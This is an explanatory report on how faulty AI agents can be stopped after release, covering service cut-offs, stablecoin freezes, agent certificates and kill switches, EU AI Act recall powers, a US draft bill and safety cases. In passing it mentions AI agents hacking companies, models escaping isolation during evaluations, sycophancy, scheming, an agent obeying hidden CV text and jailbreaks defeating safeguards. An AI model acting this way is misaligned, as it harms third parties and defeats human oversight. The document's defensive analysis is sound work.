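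Suppose a reseller in Lisbon runs an open-source agent that sells concert tickets. The agent calls a hosted model, runs on a rented server, uses a pricing skill from a public registry and sends email from an ordinary account. Buyers pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that a company issues and tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. After a bad update, the agent starts selling tickets that do not exist. The reseller is in hospital and does not answer messages.

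### Five services that can cut an agent off

The model's provider can cancel the key that the agent sends with each request. The next request fails, so the agent cannot write new listings or answer buyers, though buyers may still be able to pay for items already listed. The reseller could connect the agent to another provider or to open weights, and some owners set up such a fallback in advance. The provider may also find it hard to stop only the faulty agent. If a software vendor uses one key for 1,000 customers, cancelling it cuts off all of them.

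The hosting company can shut down the server, which stops everything on it, including programs that do not use the model. It also knows which customer rents the machine. However, someone with a backup could restart the agent at another host, and if an agent runs on a home laptop, there is no hosting company to contact. Sealed hardware does not prevent a shutdown, so Phala could have switched off the servers running Spore.fun's agents.

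A model hub or skill registry has less control over a running agent, because the agent keeps its own copies of the files it has downloaded. Deleting a file from the hub or registry affects an existing agent only if the agent needs to download it again, for example when it starts on a new server. Deletion could therefore slow an agent that spreads to new machines without affecting one that stays on the same machine.

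Each service where the agent has an account can cancel that account or its access token. The ticket marketplace can remove the listings and the email company can block messages, but neither can stop what the agent does on other services. Opening a bank account is much harder than opening a new email account, which is easy, because banks check who their customers are. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* contrasts this with blockchain finance, where a program can trade from its own address without such checks.

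| Service | What it can stop | Time to take effect | Who decides | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | New output from the model | Minutes | Provider | Another provider or open weights |
| Hosting company | Everything on the server | Minutes | Host | Another host or the owner's machine |
| Model hub or skill registry | New downloads | Minutes | Hub, registry or publisher | Mirrors and saved copies |
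| Account provider | One type of activity | Seconds to minutes | The service | A new account, if identity checks allow |
| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers of its own token | About 40 minutes in the case below | Issuer | Other tokens |

The times in the first four rows are rough estimates. They leave out the time it takes someone to notice the fault and persuade the company to act, which could easily be days.

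An agent with only one supplier for each service stops working properly when any of those suppliers refuses to serve it. If its owner has arranged two models and two hosts, cutting off one of each does little to stop the agent.

### Freezing the money

Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at an address whether a person or an agent controls it. A theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though not an AI incident, shows how quickly they can act. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion, most of it in about 20 minutes. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), Tether froze $971 million of its USDT tokens 37 minutes after the main sweep. Circle froze $823 million of its USDC three minutes later.

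Each of these tokens is a smart contract that records ownership and contains a blacklist that the issuer controls. Daodu (2026) explains in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that a blacklisted address cannot send that issuer's token but can still use the other tokens it holds.

The issuers soon froze more. Tether's chief executive gave a figure of $1.57 billion the same day, and *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) puts the two companies' total above $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm. Freezing money does not return it to its owners, and *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that further recovery may require tracing and legal action.

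The freezes in the first 40 minutes covered about 28% of the stolen money. Binance later reported that companies and networks had frozen about $3 billion, or 47%. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. Ether can sometimes still be frozen, though. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a separate network where people can also hold ether, used its power to make emergency changes to freeze 8,425 ether worth about $19 million.

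If Circle blacklisted the ticket agent's address, the agent could no longer move the USDC it had collected. It could still advertise tickets, and if it also held ether, it could keep paying for its server. Hu and Fangting compare this kind of control to quarantine. Websites stop listing the agent, issuers freeze its tokens and data services refuse its requests, but the agent keeps running.

An issuer also has to know which addresses to freeze, and an agent could use a new one for every sale. Investigators can trace payments between addresses on the public record, but they have to do so before the agent swaps the money for an asset no one can freeze.

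### Limits set in the wallet

A spending limit in the wallet, like the lending fund's daily cap, can contain a loss before anyone notices the fault, provided the agent's own key cannot change the limit.

If a wallet's $1,000 daily spending limit resets at midnight, an agent that malfunctions at 11:55 p.m. can spend $2,000 in ten minutes. Applying the limit to the previous 24 hours of spending prevents this.

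If the ticket agent's wallet key expired every Friday unless the reseller renewed it, the agent would lose access to its wallet during the reseller's hospital stay, even if nobody complained. Expiring keys are particularly useful for agents whose owners die or lose interest, but an agent that is working properly will also stop if its owner forgets to renew the key.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* presents such limits as a way to let agents do more, since owners can safely delegate tasks once they have capped the possible losses. But a limit restricts only the total amount spent, so an agent could still make 200 fraudulent payments of $5 under a $1,000 limit. A spending limit also would not protect the reseller's customers, because the ticket agent harms them by receiving money.

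### Identifiers and revocation lists

The marketplace, the email company and the stablecoin issuer each know the ticket agent by a different name. A shared identifier would let them recognise it as the same agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose three related tools:

- Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner.
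- Certification lets someone make, check and revoke claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use.
- An agent ID gives each running copy a unique identifier and can carry its certificates. It could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates.

Chan and colleagues describe what such tools should do and leave much of the design open. Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, supplies a detailed design based on the certificates that websites already use:

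1. The platform that runs the agent requests a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities online. The authority checks who owns the agent and signs a file linking its name, owner and permitted actions to a cryptographic key.
2. The agent presents the certificate to a service, such as the ticket marketplace. The service checks the signature, the expiry date, the permitted actions and whether the authority has revoked the certificate.
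3. After a revocation, the authority should update the certificate's status within 60 seconds. Services that check the status at every interaction then refuse the agent.

Revocation in this design makes services refuse the agent's requests, but the agent's program keeps running. The certificate can therefore contain the address of a "kill switch". When an authorised person sends a signed request to that address, the platform must halt the agent immediately, and the agent needs a new certificate before it can resume.

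If the kill-switch address is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked, so that an attacker can't protect a harmful agent by blocking the switch. But an outage would also stop every harmless agent that uses the same address, so Sharif recommends keeping the switch on highly reliable hosting, separate from the agents' own hosting.

Checking less often makes revocation slower. Clawdentity's *Revocation Model*, the documentation of a small identity project, describes a signed list of revoked agents that the checking software refreshes every 300 seconds by default. An agent that makes two requests a second could make up to 600 more requests after its owner revokes it, or up to 120 with a 60-second refresh interval.

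None of this affects an agent that never registered. The ticket agent has no certificate to revoke, and its email company does not ask for one. A marketplace could demand certificates from agents, but it would first have to be able to tell agents from people.

Chan and colleagues suggest that services give agents a separate entrance, called an agent channel. A service could attract agents with simpler pages and higher request limits. If malicious text began spreading from agent to agent, the service could close the channel and leave the human entrance open. Closing the channel would work poorly if few agents used it. In 2025 Chan and colleagues thought adoption might be urgent, because agents still had trouble with websites built for people. Browser agents such as Comet now use those websites, so they have less reason to use a separate channel.

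In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) rejects central revocation. Under the principle "No Administrative Identity Kill Switch", nobody running the system may erase or revoke an agent's identity. Instead, each service decides which agents to trust. In the strongest tiers, every identity requires its own physical security chip or token, so a rejected agent would need another one to return under a new name. Software-only agents can register in a lower tier without that protection.

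Sharif's and Drake's proposals are both individual drafts for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and neither has any formal standing there. Official work is also at an early stage. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk scheduled for 10 November on NIST's next steps.

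### ERC-8004: a register without an off switch

Agents on blockchains already have a widely used identity standard, *ERC-8004*. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries for agents' identities, their reputations and independent checks of their work. The identity registry opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

Registering an agent creates a token that points to a file describing the agent and listing where to reach it. The token's owner can edit the file or transfer the identity to someone else. A later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard calls the identifier "censorship-resistant" and includes no function for an outsider to revoke an agent. A customer can withdraw a review, but that does not affect the agent's registration.

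Other agents and services can still read the reviews and refuse to deal with an agent that has a bad reputation. That works only if the reviews are genuine. The standard forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can do it from another address. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as belonging to groups of accounts acting together. Without those reviewers, 87% of the rated agents on the Base blockchain had no valid reviews left.

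Building or destroying a reputation typically cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. If services automatically refused agents with bad scores, a competitor could shut out an honest agent for almost nothing.

Xiong and colleagues also found that only 3% of the agents registered on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and a live service address, or roughly 12,000 of 173,000 registrations in total. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), since updated, counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026, but warns that some people register many agents from one wallet and others use many wallets for one agent. An investigator could not rely on these registrations to find every copy of a faulty agent.

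### Who should be able to stop an agent

Outside companies need some freedom to act quickly. The Binance thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes, and a court order would probably have come too late to catch much of it. Circle acted in cooperation with law enforcement, but the issuers control the blacklists.

Quick decisions to stop an agent will often be wrong, because a check that sounds accurate can still flag mostly harmless agents when few are faulty. Suppose a hosting company automatically checks 100,000 agents, 100 of which are faulty. If the check catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 999 agents, about 91% of the flagged agents are harmless.

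Whether to stop a flagged agent depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is harmful, *H* the harm that stopping it would prevent and *W* the loss from stopping a harmless one. Stopping it does more good than harm on average if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

For the flagged agents, *p* is about 9%, so *W* must be less than about a tenth of *H*. Holding a $1 million transfer for an hour would easily pass this test if the delay costs an honest owner $100. Closing a small firm's server for a week, at a cost of $20,000, would fail unless the stop prevented more than about $210,000 of harm. A company with only an automatic warning should therefore choose a short, reversible pause and have a person review the case.

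Sharif's design would help a reviewer, because the platform has to record who used the kill switch, when and why, but it does not give the owner a way to appeal. Chan and colleagues leave open what people should be able to do if a certificate contains mistakes. As with the lending fund's pauses, each freeze or suspension could expire, perhaps after three days, unless someone independent of the company extended it.

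Innocent third parties can lose money too. Daodu warns that an issuer may blacklist someone who unknowingly received stolen tokens in a private trade. The same could happen to a customer who received a refund from the ticket agent. An issuer could limit the harm by freezing only the disputed amount, if its contract allowed that, and by compensating people whose tokens it froze by mistake. Agent IDs would similarly let a provider stop one running copy without cutting off everyone else who uses the same software.

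The hardest problem is concentration of control. Nearly all of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* relied on models from three companies, so a mistake by one of them, or a political demand on it, could stop many products at once. A compulsory worldwide revocation list would give its operator even more power. Drake tries to limit that power by separating the body that makes the rules, the operator that keeps the register and the competing companies that enrol agents. If the operator fails, another can take over from a stored copy, but there would still be only one register.

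Linking every agent to a named person would also threaten privacy. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and reveal them only when necessary, for example in a legal case. But intermediaries can fail. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them, and a study that found TRUSTe-certified sites were less trustworthy than others.

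These powers also most affect people who follow the rules. An honest small business often has one host and one payment service, while a criminal can prepare substitutes in advance or avoid registering. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that hires people to pass biometric checks for it and so acquires a fake human owner. Outside control is therefore better suited to accidents and abandoned agents than to determined attackers, though it can make attacks harder.

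It seems best to let each company briefly pause its own service to an agent, but to require outside review before several companies act on a shared blacklist or any company makes a stop permanent. For the ticket agent, the marketplace could remove the listings, the issuer could freeze the takings for three days, and the host could suspend the server without erasing it. When the reseller came out of hospital, the records would still show which customers were owed a refund.

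## Legal duties and powers to correct, withdraw or recall

The marketplace, the stablecoin issuer and the hosting company could each choose whether to stop the ticket agent. A law can take away that choice by requiring a company to repair a faulty agent or take it out of use. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules of this kind. Some already apply, but the duty that matters most to agent makers does not start until December 2027.

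### What counts as a recall in EU law

The Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall much as engineers do. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the Act's definitions, defines a withdrawal as any measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. A recall is any measure meant to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it.

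A measure counts as a recall if it is "aiming to achieve" one of these results, regardless of how many copies actually stop. Suppose a company can disable only 300 of an agent's 1,000 copies and writes to the owners of the other 700. The company could argue that it had carried out a recall even if most of those owners ignored the letter.

The definition also covers only systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who uses OpenClaw at home to sort photographs is therefore not a deployer, unlike a shop that uses it to answer customers, even though both copies have the same flaws.

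Hobby projects may fall outside these rules. Under the Act, a company makes a system available on the market when it supplies the system in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. An agent that a company offers for free therefore counts as made available, but one that a student publishes for fun may not.

### The provider's duty to correct

Under the EU AI Act, the main duty to repair a faulty system applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components of some regulated products and systems for sensitive tasks such as recruitment. If a provider has reason to think that such a system breaks the Act's rules, *Article 20* requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and to inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must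 investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

"Immediately" is less precise than the three-day deadline that CISA's directive sets US agencies for the worst flaws. It can allow time for a repair that requires training a new model, but it also makes it easier to dispute whether the provider moved fast enough.

No provider has this duty yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days beforehand the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers said they postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

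Many agents could be exempt from the duty for longer. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once the company significantly changes its design. A recruitment agent that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, and the company could keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

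This exemption could discourage thorough repairs. Suppose the recruitment agent has a fault that its maker can reduce with a small filter or remove by replacing the model. If replacing the model counts as a significant change of design, it brings the agent under all the high-risk rules, including a new assessment of whether it complies. The maker would then have a financial reason to choose the filter. Most hosted agents would probably lose the exemption soon because they change so often. It is likely to last longest for software that customers install and rarely update.

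### Asking for a model back

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are already in force. These models, such as GPT or Claude, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk then offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

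The European Commission says it will usually start with less formal technical discussions. It had already been holding these with providers for a year before its powers began on 2 August 2026. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is about €1.1 billion for a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion, so few large companies would ignore a request.

It is less clear what recalling a model would involve, because the Act defines recall only for AI systems, and a model is one part of a system. OpenAI could comply by shutting down a hosted model on its own servers and telling its cloud partners to do the same. A company that had published a model's weights could delete its own copies and ask people to stop using theirs, but whether that would satisfy the Commission is an open question.

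The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When a journalist asked on 11 September about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

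The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, October 2026). The investigation may be the first test of these powers, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

The Act's definitions exclude models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during internal security evaluations. If an unreleased model attacks another business, the Commission may have no product on the market to recall, and the company alone decides when to stop the test.

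### Orders against whole agents

The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office powers over complete AI systems, including agents. The Office alone now enforces the Act against a provider that develops both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent. Exceptions include systems in regulated products and some systems that banks provide. A national authority generally enforces the Act against a software vendor that builds an agent on another company's model.

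Where the AI Office is responsible, it can order changes and can withdraw or recall a system. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Office opens an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and notifies the company.
2. It sends the company preliminary findings and explains the measures it is considering. The company has a right to defend itself and to see the file.
3. If it confirms the breach, it publishes a decision and can order the company to comply within a reasonable period. Before ordering a withdrawal or recall, it has to notify the authority of each country concerned.
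4. If the company does not comply, the Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

The daily penalty could reach €5 million for the company with a turnover of €36.5 billion, but 5% of turnover is zero for a group of volunteers with no income. The penalty therefore has the least effect on the projects that are also hardest to reach by technical means.

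The procedure is slower than most of the repairs that providers have made themselves. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the Office has up to four months to announce whether it will act, whereas OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. Formal orders are therefore more useful against a company that refuses to repair a fault, or keeps repairing it badly, than in an emergency.

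An order also requires a breach of a rule that already applies. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, an agent that leaked passwords in December 2026 would not break them, even if a company used it for recruitment. For now, the rules the Office can enforce are mostly the Act's bans and its transparency rules, such as the requirement that chatbots tell users they are talking to a machine.

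### A ban that takes account of how a system was released

One of those bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, already includes a duty to correct. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The provider of a general image generator also breaks the law if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or hears about.

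An explanatory passage in the Digital Omnibus says that corrections must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. A provider that keeps control, for instance by running the system on its own website, might have to follow up reports of misuse. Authorities could expect less of a publisher of open weights after release, though the publisher could still offer a safer version and warn users.

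This is fair, since a legal duty to do the impossible would only punish people for publishing. But it also lets a company reduce its later duties by giving up control at the start. The ban partly prevents this by requiring adequate safeguards before release. The law lists several, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs. A publisher of weights can use the first two, but whoever downloads the model can remove its filters and often its refusals.

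The limit to "significant technical modification" then matters. The original publisher is probably not responsible for the result if someone has to retrain the model to get past its safeguards, but probably is if a user only has to delete one line from a settings file. Between these cases are models whose safeguards a stranger can remove in an afternoon with free software, and authorities will have to decide whether the publisher is responsible for what happens then.

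### A US proposal to block dangerous models

In autumn 2026, US lawmakers were still debating when the federal government should be able to stop a model. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), federal officials could halt the release or use of a model only where there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

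Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test the developers and their most advanced models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. If the evaluators found that one of the listed risks was imminent, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government would then have to convince a court before blocking the model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

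Few of the faults that providers have fixed so far would meet this test. GPT-4o's sycophancy was not one of the three listed dangers. An agent that leaked passwords might count as a cyberattack risk, but only if the government could show that more than $1 billion in damage, or dozens of deaths or serious injuries, was imminent. Companies would deal with faults that didn't meet the test themselves or under other laws.

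The 72 hours also start only after someone has noticed the danger, the evaluators have assessed it, and a court has decided the case. The developer of a hosted model could act sooner, without an order. But if the developer disagreed that the model was dangerous, people could keep using it until the court decided.

The requirement of imminent harm works worst for models that nobody can recall. Before a company publishes a model's weights, the government can still keep anyone from downloading them, but it may have little evidence that a disaster is close. Such evidence is more likely to appear once people start adapting the model, and by then an order against the developer would leave the downloaded copies running. A test based on how much harm the published model could do, including after hostile fine-tuning, would let the government act before publication, while an order could still work.

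One reason to make such an order hard to obtain is that a government with broad power to block models could use it to punish a company it disliked, as the dispute over Claude suggests. Congress could guard against this by allowing an emergency order that expires after a few days unless a court extends it. This would be faster than the draft's process and still give the developer a hearing.

Critics mainly objected that the draft would restrict the government's ability to act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argues that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. The draft would also override some state laws, though Stanciuc reports that Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised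 to rewrite it.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. This did not reassure Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, because circulating a bill normally signals what a company would accept.

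### One fault under four architectures

Suppose it is 2028 and the EU's duty to correct applies to recruitment agents. Researchers discover that one agent obeys hidden text in applicants' CVs. An applicant can use hidden text to move to the top of the list, or to make the agent email other applicants' details. Who has to act depends on how companies have deployed the agent.

| Architecture | Who has to act | What an authority can demand | What that party can do |
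|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant, with one maker for model and agent | The maker | AI Office: correction, withdrawal or recall | Repair or stop every copy |
| Enterprise deployment on another company's model | The vendor; the model's developer for the model itself | National authority: the same measures from the vendor. Commission: a request to the model's developer | Repair copies on the vendor's servers; notify customers with private installations |
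| Locally run agent with open weights | Often the business that turned a general agent into a recruitment tool; the publisher for the model | National authority: the same measures from the business. Commission: a request to the publisher | The business can stop its own copies; the publisher can release a better version and delete its own files |
| Blockchain-based agent | Whoever offers the agent under their own name, if anyone can identify them | National authority: the same measures from that person or group | Stop the server; change the contract only with an upgrade key |

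The hosted case is the simplest, since one company has both the legal duty and the technical means to fulfil it. In the enterprise case, the vendor may have to rely on a customer to act. The vendor must tell its customers about the fault, and a customer who keeps running a private installation after that can no longer claim ignorance. While waiting for a corrected model, the vendor can disable the agent, which counts as a corrective action under Article 20.

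The party responsible for the local agent may be a small business that does not realise it has any duties. If the business uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk task such as recruitment, it can become the agent's provider in law, and the original developer stops being the provider of that version. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original developer must then give the business technical documentation, information about known faults, and access for testing, unless it clearly stated in advance that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. An open-source project could easily add such a statement to its documentation, and the business would then have to find and fix the fault without the project's help.

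The rules for suppliers are also hard to apply to open weights. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on what information and technical help the supplier will give. The law exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. OpenAI, for example, cannot sign an agreement with everyone who might use gpt-oss for recruitment. A public register where businesses could sign up for warnings about faults would be a more realistic way to tell them about new versions.

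An authority may first have to work out who should receive an order about the blockchain-based agent. The Act's definition of a provider includes companies, individuals and "other" bodies, but it is unclear whether it would cover thousands of token holders who vote on changes. An authority would probably start with whoever runs the server, because they can stop the agent from reading any more CVs. An order to change the smart contract would work only if someone held an upgrade key. If token holders control that key, enough of them would also have to vote for the repair.

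Heavier fines would not give anyone the technical means to carry out an order. Lawmakers could instead require providers of high-risk agents to show, before they start selling, that they can disable the copies they supply and contact the organisations that use them. A recruitment agent hosted on a vendor's servers would easily pass, but an agent that anyone could download anonymously would fail unless its publisher asked businesses to register first.

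Such a rule would have drawbacks. Customers like the Pentagon may have good reasons for not letting a vendor switch off their software, and people who run agents at home may object to registering. For private installations, the law could let only the customer control the off switch, if the customer agreed to use it within a fixed time after a serious warning. Lawmakers could also limit the requirement to high-risk uses, so that someone using an agent to sort photographs at home would not have to give up any control.

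## How deployment architecture enters a safety case

If lawmakers required providers to show that they can disable their agents, each provider would have to present evidence that an authority could check. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. AI developers have begun to use safety cases too. The claims a developer can truthfully make in a safety case depend partly on who can still change or stop the agent after release.

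### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is material reviewers can trust, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose the maker of the recruitment agent claims that the agent will not email applicants' details to strangers. As evidence, the maker reports that a filter stopped all 10,000 test emails to unknown addresses. The maker then has to argue that those emails resemble the ones an attacker would get the agent to send. A reviewer could accept the test results and still reject this argument, for example because every test email was in English.

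Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add two components: the objectives the system has to meet, and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, and that critics think they can give false assurance, although most practitioners consider them effective.

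### Where deployment assumptions enter

Deployment architecture belongs mainly in the scope of a safety case. In Buhl and colleagues' example, anyone with a free online account can use the model through an API, and an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected misuse to staff. Neither condition would hold for a downloaded copy. If the developer published the weights, it would need a new safety case, even though the model had not changed.

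The sketch also leaves a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the case expires and the developer has to prepare a new one. A publisher of open weights could not withdraw the model at that point, so its original case would have to cover the whole time people are likely to use the model.

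In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) have developers justify their deployment assumptions as a separate step. The developer first describes the whole system and lists the outcomes it must prevent. It then defends its assumptions about the setting, such as "AI system weights are secure from human actors", before analysing how the AI could cause harm. The whole system includes people and procedures as well as software, so a plan for recalling the agent is part of what reviewers assess.

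Each safety case covers a limited "deployment window". Clymer and colleagues want auditors to revoke a system's certification if new evidence undermines the case, but revocation would stop only the copies that someone can still shut down.

Developers sometimes leave the deployment setting vague in a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of a published argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about four person-months. Google DeepMind had argued that the model lacked the abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether the argument covered only the model or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. The argument applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by one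 research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

DeepMind also did not state what observations would invalidate the case. The reviewers thought this important because the case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which the company is trying to improve. It was unclear whether DeepMind used the document to decide on deployment or wrote it only as research, so the gaps do not show that the company deployed the model carelessly. But anyone using such a case to approve a deployment would need to know where the copies were running before judging whether staff could stop them.

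### Arguments that rely on later repair

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, which differ in how much they depend on someone being able to intervene after release.

| Type | What the developer argues | Dependence on later repair |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Low, if the tests allow for later changes to the model |
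| Control | The AI cannot cause a catastrophe while certain safeguards are in place | High, since someone has to maintain the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves well | Varies; users who can retrain the model may change its behaviour |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | Depends on what the advisers assumed |

An inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the model. Testers therefore imagine what people could do with unrestricted access, design safer tasks that require similar abilities, and fine-tune the model to perform those tasks. The developer can argue inability if the model still fails and would keep failing after any changes likely during the deployment window.

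Even this argument can depend on later action. Testers are unlikely to find the best possible software to put around a model, so Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor progress in such software and reassess the model. As with gpt-oss, reassessment helps little if nobody can act on a bad result.

Control arguments depend much more on the deployment architecture, because an operator loses most of its safeguards when it publishes the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) therefore includes a check, before a model's weights are published, on whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning.

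*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's safety rules, describes misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes because small cases will probably appear before large ones, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is plausible for harms that grow gradually, but it assumes that the company will notice the small cases and be willing to withdraw the model, which may be difficult with one as popular as GPT-4o.

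### A safety case with a one-month deadline

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how response time can become part of a safety case. It describes a hypothetical developer that offers an AI assistant through an API. Without safeguards, the assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that the assistant is incapable of this. It argues instead that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold.

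The developer first hires a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards. They work through a set of harmful requests and record how long it takes to get useful answers. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add. An "uplift model" then uses these times to estimate the risk:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) g(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts to cause harm in a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt. The function g(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

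In this model, safeguards reduce risk by making misuse slower. Suppose a novice needs 50 answers and could get them in ten days from an unprotected assistant, at five a day. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and some people will give up before then.

The red team keeps looking for weaknesses after release. If its results suggest that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues say the month is an arbitrary placeholder for a developer's own conservative estimate of the time it needs. They recommend that developers practise their response before release.

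To test whether a one-month response is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the assistant to answer any question as if it had no safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to use the answers. A developer that needs one month to respond would therefore have up to two months to notice the jailbreak. They stress that the model is simple and its inputs highly uncertain, so the three months are an illustration, not an estimate for any real product.

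The method works badly if someone can cause serious harm with a few requests or within a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle such fast threats.

The same argument would be harder for other architectures. If the customer had pinned the model, the month would have to include the customer's tests. In a private installation, the developer could not promise to notice the attack within two months.

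The argument fails for open weights. The publisher cannot correct the copies within a month, nor can it claim that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support that claim by saying that nobody outside the developer seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A publisher would instead have to argue that the model is incapable of causing unacceptable harm, or show that society could withstand its misuse.

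### Counting exposure in copy-days

A developer can compare architectures by counting unfixed copy-days. One faulty copy running for one day adds one copy-day, as do two faulty copies running for half a day each.

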